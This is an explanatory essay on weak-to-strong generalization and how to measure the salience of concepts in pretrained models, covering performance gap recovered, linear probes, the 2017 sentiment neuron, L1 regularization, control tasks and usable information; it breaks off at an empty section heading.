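# Measuring and raising the salience of target concepts in a pretrained student model

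## The question: does the student already have the concept?

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then adapt the model to a particular job by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples, each labeled with the desired answer. This works well when the labels are good. For some jobs nobody can supply good labels, so developers use labels from a source less capable than the model being trained, such as a smaller model or a person judging work outside their expertise.

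A strong pretrained model trained on imperfect labels often ends up more accurate than the source of those labels, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. One explanation is that the strong model, the student, already separates the relevant cases internally. For example, pretraining on a lot of code may have left the student with an internal distinction between programs that work and programs that don't. The labels then only have to indicate which distinction to use, and labels that are right 70% of the time can still do that. Researchers describe such a concept as salient to the student. They have no agreed formal definition of salience, and much of their work on it involves trying to measure it, raise it, and check whether it explains the gains in accuracy.

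The student might instead simply copy its supervisor. Suppose a small model labels a thousand programs as correct or incorrect and has a habit of approving long, tidy ones. The rule "the program works" fits most of the labels, but "the small model would approve this program" fits all of them, so training to minimise disagreement with the labels favours the second rule. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study from the AI developer OpenAI, describes both possibilities. The student might imitate the supervisor, errors included, or the supervisor might merely elicit an ability that pretraining had already produced. The paper's reason to hope for elicitation is that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked.

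### The weak-to-strong experiment

To find out which happens, Burns and colleagues ran a three-step experiment that later work has mostly kept. First, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset and used it to predict labels for the other half. These predictions are the weak labels. Second, they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels alone. Third, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's accuracy, the strong ceiling, estimates how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

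The three accuracies combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student gains 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduces its supervisor exactly gets 0, because it is right and wrong on the same examples. A student that does as well as it would have done with correct labels gets 1.

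PGR can be extreme when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling, because the denominator is then small. With the supervisor at 60% and the ceiling at 60.1%, a student at 61.5% has a PGR of 1500% for a gain of 1.5 points. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports two such values on open datasets of human preferences, 1537.5% and −1315.4%. (A negative value means that the student scored below its supervisor.) PGRs from different studies can also be based on different metrics. Burns and colleagues used accuracy, while the research group EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. PGR is therefore best read alongside the raw scores.

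### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Their baseline, naive fine-tuning, trains the student on the weak supervisor's labels with nothing added. The student beat its supervisor in almost every pairing, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned each benchmark into a yes-or-no task with balanced classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The student recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

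Results on chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best move in a position, were more mixed. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% with supervisors only a little smaller than the student. For a fixed supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the trend on the language benchmarks.

Reward modeling went worst. A reward model predicts which of two responses people prefer. It assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

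$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers train chat assistants against reward models, so of the three tasks this one is nearest to the supervision problem that motivated the study. On the comparison data behind ChatGPT's own reward models, the students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap. PGR almost never passed 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size.

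These figures date from December 2023. The language result has replicated on open models: EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the scores left room for one. Preference data has remained difficult for hand-tuned methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on open chat-preference data and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that nine AI agents then raised this to 0.97 in five days. When the team applied one of the agents' best methods to Anthropic's production preference data, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

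### Salience as an explanation

Burns and colleagues left open why the same procedure recovers half the gap on one kind of task and a tenth on another, but they offered salience as one intuition for when weak supervision might succeed. In pretraining text, a model constantly encounters distinctions such as whether a film review is positive or whether an answer to a science question is right. What a particular group of raters liked about a chatbot's replies may be much less clearly defined.

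They had some evidence for the general idea. On seven of the language benchmarks, they compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which puts five correctly labelled examples in the model's input and involves no training. Few-shot prompting did poorly at most model sizes, but for the largest models it became competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Five examples cannot teach a model much about science, so the ability must have been there beforehand. They also reported that extra next-token training on the reward-modeling conversations raised PGR, and that training on weak labels made the correct answer easier to read from the student's activations.

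None of this isolates salience as the cause, since the supervisors' errors may be easier to copy on some tasks than on others. Burns and colleagues also worried about what they called pretraining leakage. Text written by people contains human-level answers to many benchmark questions, so the student may have seen the task in pretraining, and the language results would then overstate how well the method works. As a partial check, they tested a student pretrained on images without any class labels. It still did much better than AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that supervised it, so weak labels can bring out a distinction that the student had never seen labeled in pretraining.

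There is better evidence that pretraining matters, whatever it contributes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) tested students taken from hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two open families of language models. Students from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, and gains appeared only as pretraining progressed. The size of the gains also correlated with the extent to which the student represented concepts as directions in its activation space.

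Yao and colleagues give a mathematical account of why this might happen. Inputs are random vectors in $d$ dimensions with extra variance along one direction $\mathbf{v}$, which represents the dominant concept that pretraining extracts. The correct label depends on a target direction $\mathbf{v}_*$, and the coefficient $\rho = |\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{v}_*|$ measures how well the two align. A student that starts from random weights has a correlation with the target of order $d^{-1/2}$, which vanishes as $d$ grows. They prove that such a student fails to learn hard enough concepts even from correct labels. Pretraining that aligns with the task starts the student close enough to the target to learn it from imperfect labels. In this model, $\rho$ plays much the same role as salience in the informal explanation, but nobody can compute it for a real language model because the target direction is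 unknown. They also acknowledge theoretical work in which weak-to-strong gains arise without pretraining, under particular assumptions about regularization or architecture.

*A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) also treats the problem as the transfer of a latent concept, and proves that weak supervision can succeed by eliciting what a pretrained model already contains. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version, the weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's flawed heuristics than for the truth, because the heuristics fit them better, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. On this view, salience is the prior. This would also explain why too much training on weak labels does harm. Every wrong label is evidence against the truth while the prior stays fixed, so with enough labels the evidence outweighs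 the prior. Similarly, Burns and colleagues noted that a student that perfectly fits unlimited weak labels has a PGR of zero.

### Three readings of "salience"

Burns and colleagues listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among the questions for future research. In practice, people use the word in three ways, and a concept can be salient in one sense but not in another.

One reading is that the concept can be read off linearly. For each input a model computes a vector of internal activations $\mathbf{h}$, its representation of that input. A linear probe is a linear classifier on top of that vector. For a yes-or-no concept it predicts

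$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

and training adjusts only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes in this form and stressed that they leave the model's own training untouched, so that they measure only how linearly separable the classes already are at a given layer. Fitting one is a convex problem, with no bad local minima to get stuck in. Theory often builds this reading in: *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the student's pretrained knowledge sits in linear subspaces, one per task. Real models satisfy the assumption only in part. On a subset of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues got 72% average accuracy from linear probes with correct labels, against 82% from full fine-tuning.

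A high probe score also shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore classes it as correlational evidence.

On another reading, a concept is salient if the student can learn it from few labels. This can be measured by few-shot prompting or by few-label linear separability, which is the accuracy of a probe trained on only a handful of correct labels. This reading is closer to the intuition that labels only have to point to a concept the student already has. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) asks how best to spend a labelling budget on the binary language tasks from the OpenAI study. In its experiments, label quantity matters most in one regime and label quality in another. Between them is a regime where a mixture of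 cheap and good labels gives higher accuracy at lower cost than either kind alone.

On the last reading, a concept is salient if it stands out against the other concepts that the student could latch onto. Some researchers look for such a concept without labels. An appendix to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes taking the difference between a model's activations on the two opposite answers to a question, then finding the direction along which these differences vary most. It cautions that variance can mislead as a measure, because one can rescale a direction without changing the model's behaviour if later layers compensate. It therefore also offers a "Bimodal Salience Search", which needs no labels either and scores directions by how well they cluster the examples.

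The answer can depend on which reading we use. Suppose that a student's representations of chatbot answers vary widely with the answer's length and only slightly with its correctness. A probe trained on ten thousand correct labels finds the correctness direction and scores well, so correctness is linearly readable. With ten labels, the probe mostly picks up length and other broad differences that happen to line up with the labels, so correctness is hard to learn from few examples. And if the weak supervisor rates long answers higher, length fits the weak labels better than correctness does.

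The comparative reading can also fail when the student can learn the concept from a few labels. Suppose "the answer is correct" and "the supervisor would approve" are both easy to learn. A few correct labels on answers where the two disagree would teach the student which concept is meant, but weak labels match the supervisor's judgment in exactly those cases. Burns and colleagues expected this problem to get worse, because their students had little exposure to small language models' judgments, whereas models that learn from human text will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones.

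### Measuring without correct labels

Nearly all of these measures require correct labels, and a weak supervisor is by definition short of them. A probe needs them for both training and scoring. Few-shot prompting needs only a few, while PGR needs them to measure the student's accuracy, the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their own work depended on correct labels, which they consulted many times while developing methods. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4 and about half the language benchmarks.

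One of their side experiments suggests how much the missing labels would help. Students often improve early in training and then get worse as they fit the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried stopping each student at its best point on correct test labels, which they called "cheating". This raised PGR on the language benchmarks by about 10 percentage points over stopping by agreement with the weak labels, which did not identify the best point.

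The recent result of 0.97 on chat preferences also depended on correct labels. Wen and colleagues removed these labels from the agents' working environment but let the agents submit unlimited predictions to a server, which used the labels to compute a PGR for each attempt. The agents were therefore searching for a method using information that a real weak supervisor would lack.

Burns and colleagues suggested properties that one might check without correct labels: the right generalization should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, require little change to the student, and be consistent across related questions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had already proved that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, can satisfy the consistency conditions behind a leading label-free method. In their experiments, such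 methods picked up the most prominent feature of the activations, which in several settings was not the truth. A label-free search can therefore find a salient concept but cannot guarantee that it is the target concept. EleutherAI reached a compatible conclusion about weak-to-strong training, finding that it takes a signal more reliable than naive human supervision to confirm that a student has generalized in the desired direction.

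## Learning to predict text makes sentiment readable from a few labels, 2015 to 2018

The idea that labels only need to identify something the model already represents grew out of work on document classification, where labels were scarce and unlabeled text was plentiful. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) classified documents with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one step at a time and update an internal state. Training from random weights was fragile, and on IMDB, a collection of movie reviews labeled positive or negative, it broke down when they made the network larger. So they first trained the network on unlabeled text, then trained all of its weights further on classification.

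Dai and Le used unlabeled text to pretrain a network either as a language model or as a sequence autoencoder, which reads a whole document and then has to reproduce it. IMDB has 25,000 labeled and 50,000 unlabeled training reviews. An LSTM trained from random weights misclassified 13.50% of test reviews, and one pretrained as an autoencoder misclassified 7.24%. For the LSTM pretrained as a language model, they give 7.64% in their results table and 8.98% in their text. Both figures are a little worse than the autoencoder's, and Dai and Le suggested that predicting the next few words is too short-term an objective.

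Their experiment on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of one-sentence movie reviews, shows the benefit of unlabeled text more clearly. With the same labels each time, the autoencoder's error was 20.3% with no outside text, 18.6% after pretraining on IMDB reviews and 16.7% after pretraining on 7.9 million Amazon movie reviews. Only one method in their comparison had a lower error, 14.6%, and it used labels for 215,154 additional phrases. Language-model pretraining without outside text did not help here, with an error of 21.7%.

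Other groups confirmed the benefit. *Variational Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (2016) re-implemented the language-model version on IMDB with some of the labels removed, and found that it beat the paper's own method. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) also used the language-model version and found it very effective on every dataset tried.

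These experiments cannot show what the pretrained network had learned, because classification training then changed all of its weights. Pretraining might have taught the network something about sentiment, or it might only have made optimization easier. Distinguishing these explanations requires freezing the pretrained model and testing what a simple classifier can predict from its activations.

### The sentiment unit

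Earlier frozen sentence representations had lagged behind supervised models. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), at OpenAI, suspected that this was partly because the training text differed from the test text, since one well-known model had learned from novels and was then tested on consumer reviews. For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they therefore chose training text close to the target task, 82 million Amazon product reviews totaling about 38 billion bytes (in English text, a byte is usually one character).

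The model was a single-layer LSTM with 4,096 units. It used the multiplicative variant, which learned faster in the paper's tests. It was trained only to predict the next byte, in one pass through the data that took a month on four GPUs.

To test the model, they ran each labeled text through it and recorded the final values of its 4,096 memory cells. They then fitted a linear probe, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on its weights, to these values. The probe reached 91.8% accuracy on the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of movie-review sentences. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models.

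The small number of labels it needed was more surprising. Radford and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of labeled examples, averaging 100 runs at each point. According to OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 11 labels were enough to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920 labeled sentences, and 232 were enough to match the ensemble.

The probe's weights were concentrated on very few units, and one unit tracked sentiment by itself. Its final values over IMDB reviews formed two well-separated humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value at 1 or −1 during generation made the model produce positive or negative reviews, although the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences.

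*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), a later version submitted to a conference, adds a second model that differed only in how it parameterized its weights. The best single unit in that model scored 92.42% on IMDB, which suggests that the sentiment unit in the first model was not an accident of a single training run.

### Why predicting text creates the feature

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the model recovered sentiment so cleanly. They suggested that sentiment is a strong predictor of the rest of a review. For example, if a review begins "It broke within a day", phrases like "waste of money" become more likely to follow and "highly recommended" becomes less likely. The model's training loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to each byte that actually came next. A model that keeps track of whether the review is favorable can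 therefore lower its loss at many later points, so training favors keeping track of it.

This explains why a model would store sentiment somewhere, but not why a linear probe can read it. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, supply the missing step. A typical neural language model turns the text so far, $s$, into a vector $f(s)$, and gives each word $w$ a probability that depends on the product of $f(s)$ with that word's embedding $\phi_w$:

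$$p(w \mid s) = \frac{e^{f(s)^\top \phi_w}}{Z_s}$$

where $Z_s$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Now compare two words. The normalizing term cancels, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p(\text{great} \mid s)}{p(\text{terrible} \mid s)} = f(s)^\top(\phi_{\text{great}} - \phi_{\text{terrible}})$$

The right-hand side is a linear function of the model's features, and its sign classifies the review if "great" is more likely than "terrible" after favorable reviews and less likely after unfavorable ones. Saunshi and colleagues add a prompt such as "This movie is" to the end of each review because the model would otherwise give most of the probability to words that start a new sentence, like "The".

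Their formal result covers natural tasks. A classification task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities, with no weight larger than $B$ in size, solves it with a loss of at most $\tau$. They prove that if a language model's prediction loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, its features solve natural tasks linearly with an error of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Better text prediction therefore strengthens this guarantee, provided the concept affects which words come next. Movie sentiment and news topics meet this condition, since the researchers could classify both using the probabilities of a small set of words. Whether raters would prefer one chatbot reply to another may have little effect on the words that follow the reply in ordinary text, so the guarantee may be much weaker for predicting that preference.

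The theorem only approximately explains the 2017 result, because Radford and colleagues probed the memory cells of a byte-level model, which come one step before the vector $f(s)$. It also doesn't explain why sentiment ended up in a single unit. They guessed that an LSTM may be encouraged to give a concept its own unit because its gates multiply the state element by element.

### Why the L1 penalty needs few labels

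With 11 labels and 4,096 units, a probe has far more weights than examples. If every unit were a coin flip unrelated to sentiment, about four of them would still split 11 labels perfectly by chance ($4096 \times 2/2^{11}$). The probe needs some reason to ignore most of the units, and the penalty provides it. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, compares the two standard penalties for logistic regression, where training maximizes

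$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta) - \alpha R(\theta)$$

over $m$ labeled examples, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For L1, $R(\theta)$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and for L2 it is the sum of their squares.

An L1 penalty adds $\alpha$ to the loss per unit of weight, even near zero, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless its feature improves the fit by more than that. An L2 penalty is tiny for small weights, so nearly every weight moves a little, and thousands of chance correlations add up to noise. L1 also favors features whose values differ widely between the classes, because a small weight on such a feature is enough to separate them. The two humps in the sentiment unit's values suggest that it was such a feature.

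Ng proves that with L1 the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, while with L2 it grows at least linearly in the worst case. In one of his experiments, only one feature was relevant and the probe had 100 training examples. As he raised the total number of features to 1,000, the L1 probe's error stayed low while the L2 probe's approached 50%, which is chance level.

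L2 logistic regression is rotationally invariant, meaning its predictions don't change if we rotate the feature space so that each new feature is a mixture of the old ones. L1 lacks this property, and its advantage depends on the concept lying along one or a few of the original units. It has no such advantage when the concept is distributed across all 4,096 units. An L2 probe may still learn such a concept quickly if the two classes are far apart relative to the overall spread of the data, which Ng notes governs how well margin-based classifiers generalize.

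### Few-label linear separability as a procedure

The 2017 label curve gives us a way to measure how readily a frozen model yields a concept:

1. Freeze the model and compute a representation $\mathbf{h}$ for every labeled text, always from the same layer and position.
2. Draw $n$ labeled examples at random and fit a linear probe to them.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on a fixed test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh draws, and record the mean and the spread.
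5. Do the same for other values of $n$, and plot accuracy against $n$.

With $R$ draws $S_1, \dots, S_R$ of size $n$, the height of the curve is

$$A(n) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \text{accuracy}(\text{probe fitted to } S_r)$$

A concept is salient in the few-label sense if this curve is high at small $n$. Later researchers summarized each curve as a single number, such as how many labels are needed to reach a given accuracy (sample complexity) or how many bits are needed to transmit the labels (description length).

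The choice of penalty affects the curve most at small $n$, and a concept that has its own unit will appear more salient with an L1 probe than with an L2 probe. Choosing the penalty's strength also takes labels. Ng held out 30% of his examples for this and counted them in the labeling budget. Reporting accuracy "from ten labels" after tuning the penalty on several hundred validation labels leaves those labels out of the count.

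The choice of $n$ can change which model scores higher. On 598,000 Yelp business reviews, the 2017 model's accuracy leveled off after about ten labels, rising by little more than a percentage point as the number of labels grew another ten-thousandfold. With all the labels it scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used 500,000 word sequences as features. The linear classifier would presumably have done far worse with ten labels.

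The average also doesn't show how much the results depend on which examples happen to be labeled. With four labels from two balanced classes, one draw in eight contains only one class, so the probe can't learn to tell the two apart. Radford and colleagues plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles of their runs as well as the mean. Those percentiles matter because a developer with ten labels gets only one draw.

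A probe's accuracy also depends on which state it reads. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, and accuracy from the 2017 model's final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Averaging the cell states over the whole text gave 89.13% on the altered sentences, but 88.03% on the unaltered ones, lower than the final state's 91.76%. The final state partly records how a text ends, so a probe on it may measure something narrower than the sentiment of the whole text.

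### Other kinds of text

The 2017 model's advantage shrank on text that was less like product reviews. It set new records on sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and from customer reviews. On MPQA, a test of opinion polarity, it scored 88.5% against 93.3% for a supervised model, even though polarity is close to sentiment, which it had learned well. On SICK, which tests how well a model judges whether two sentences are related in meaning, its predictions correlated with the correct scores at 0.792, against 0.858 for the model trained on novels. Radford and colleagues pointed out that SICK contains sentences about images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", which are unlike product reviews.

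Radford and colleagues gave a similar reason for the plateau on Yelp. Business reviews discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which product reviews rarely mention. Long documents were also harder, probably because a byte-level model relies mostly on the last few sentences. High few-label accuracy on SST is therefore specific to a combination of model, concept and kind of text. Radford and colleagues proposed training on a wider mix of text. Others later tried a narrower remedy, continuing language-model training on text from the target domain or task.

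### How much the single unit mattered

Radford and colleagues had inferred from the small gap between one unit and all 4,096 that almost all of the model's information about sentiment sat in that unit. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by deleting the unit from the features and training the classifier again. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Features given to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
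|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit alone. The model evidently stored sentiment redundantly, and the 2017 inference was wrong. But they trained on 70% of each dataset, which was thousands of labels, so their result does little to undermine the few-label finding. A probe can combine scattered units to predict sentiment when it has thousands of labels but probably not when it has 11, and a single unit that already combines that information is then very useful. Redrawing the label curve without the sentiment unit would have settled the question, but they did not do this.

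Deleting a unit from a probe's inputs also doesn't show whether the model itself uses the feature. Testing that requires intervening while the model runs. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* with GPT-2 and Pythia models, which use the transformer architecture behind current language models. They found one direction in activation space that mostly captures sentiment. Removing it eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on SST, so a model at 90% would fall to about 60%. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar effect in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where removing such a direction cut sentiment accuracy by 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested.

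In these transformers the sentiment direction is spread across many units, so an L1 probe on individual units no longer has the advantage it had in 2017. Sentiment can still be very easy to find. Tigges and colleagues recovered the direction by clustering the activations of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two groups, without giving the algorithm the labels.

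## From probe accuracy to the cost of extracting a concept, 2016 to 2022

Drawing a few-label curve can mean training hundreds of probes. Most researchers who took up probing after 2016 instead trained one probe on all their labels and took a high accuracy, such as 97%, as evidence that the model had learned the concept. However, the probe also learns from the labels. The 2016 paper that introduced probes used linear ones, but by 2019 small neural networks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) were at least as popular. An MLP with a thousand hidden units and a million labeled words to train on can learn much of a task by itself, and then the representation only has to identify the input.

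*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Other researchers replaced accuracy with the number of bits or labels needed to extract a concept.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's main test was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The probe's inputs were representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of word embeddings that ignore context.

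They paired this with a control task that uses the same words and tags, but gives each distinct word one randomly chosen tag wherever it appears. "Pizza", for example, might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Pretraining cannot have taught ELMo these assignments, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

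On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it was barely better at tagging but much better at memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

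In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP found "proper noun" and "looks plural" separately in the representation and used its extra capacity to combine them.

Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared representations. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an LSTM with untrained weights running on ELMo's word embeddings. The probe was only 0.3 points more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, against 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the untrained network get much of their accuracy from recognizing individual words, which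 is harder to do from the second layer.

Selectivity has drawn two criticisms. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorize badly. They saw no reason to penalize memorization, because people also learn words by memorizing them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy reflects only what the probe itself learns. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot encode anything about randomly assigned labels.

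Control tasks are also harder to build for the concepts that matter in weak-to-strong training. Word-level controls work because the same word appears in both training and test data, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) reused the method almost unchanged for part-of-speech tags. A concept like "this answer is correct" applies to a whole answer, and answers rarely repeat. If we gave each answer its own random label, every probe would score about 50% on new answers, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus 50 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks roughly as random labels assigned to inputs, which omits the repetition that makes the original version informative.

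A control for a large language model therefore needs some other property that repeats. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes read hidden states from the step-by-step reasoning of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers had positive selectivity against the shuffled control, with mean ROC AUC differences of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

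### Pretraining adds no information

Pimentel and colleagues had a deeper objection to the whole debate about probe size. They argued that if the goal of probing is to find out how much information a representation $R$ holds about a label $T$, we should use the standard definition of information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the entropy of the label, which is how uncertain we are about it beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. We can't compute the second term directly, but any probe $q$ gives an upper estimate of it through its average loss $H_q(T \mid R)$, and therefore

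$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe tightens this bound. On this view, we should always use the most accurate probe we can train, however complex, and there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation encoding it.

Under the same definition, the representation of a sentence in BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and processing can't add information about the label. Two different sentences also practically never produce the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them, which means no information is lost. The argument applies to any model whose representations can be inverted, including an untrained one, so pretraining must improve something other than the amount of information.

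Pimentel and colleagues estimated, for 11 languages, how much information about part of speech multilingual BERT and fastText contain. FastText gives each word one fixed vector. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower than the estimate for fastText, which is impossible for the true quantities, because one can in principle recover the word itself, and so its fastText vector, from BERT's vector. With the available training data, the probes had failed to extract all the information in BERT's vectors. They concluded that the field should define "ease of extraction" rigorously, and said they knew of only one possible attempt to do so.

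### Usable information

That possible exception was Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their motivating case is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the standard sense it holds as much information as the plain text. For any realistic reader it is useless until decrypted. They therefore defined information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that the reader is allowed to use. Each model $f$ in the family takes an input, or a blank input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for each label. The two uncertainties become the lowest average losses that the family can achieve:

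$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which seeing the input lowers the loss, which is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ minus $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of linear probes and $X$ is a model's activations, it is the number of bits about the concept that a linear probe can extract. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is 1 bit, so if the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits, a linear probe can extract 0.7 bits from the activations.

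Processing can increase usable information. Decrypting a message raises its usable information from almost nothing to a lot, and Xu and colleagues justify representation learning in the same way. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a feature creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. This resolves the paradox in Pimentel and colleagues' theorem. It also fits the salience hypothesis, since pretraining would make a concept more usable without adding information about it.

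The definition makes the dependence on the probe explicit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as relative to the observer, so one concept can have high $\mathcal{V}$-information for MLPs and almost none for linear probes. The definition doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but any estimate does. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the family. In one linear case they work out, where the inputs, outputs and weights all have length at most 1, the formula guarantees an error below 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) with 90% probability, given about 99,000 examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a typical estimate is probably much better.

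A larger problem with using $\mathcal{V}$-information to measure salience is that it depends on the best model in the family but not on how many labels it takes to find that model. Two concepts have the same $\mathcal{V}$-information if their best linear probes have the same loss, even if one concept takes 10 labels to learn and the other takes 100,000.

### Usable information one example at a time

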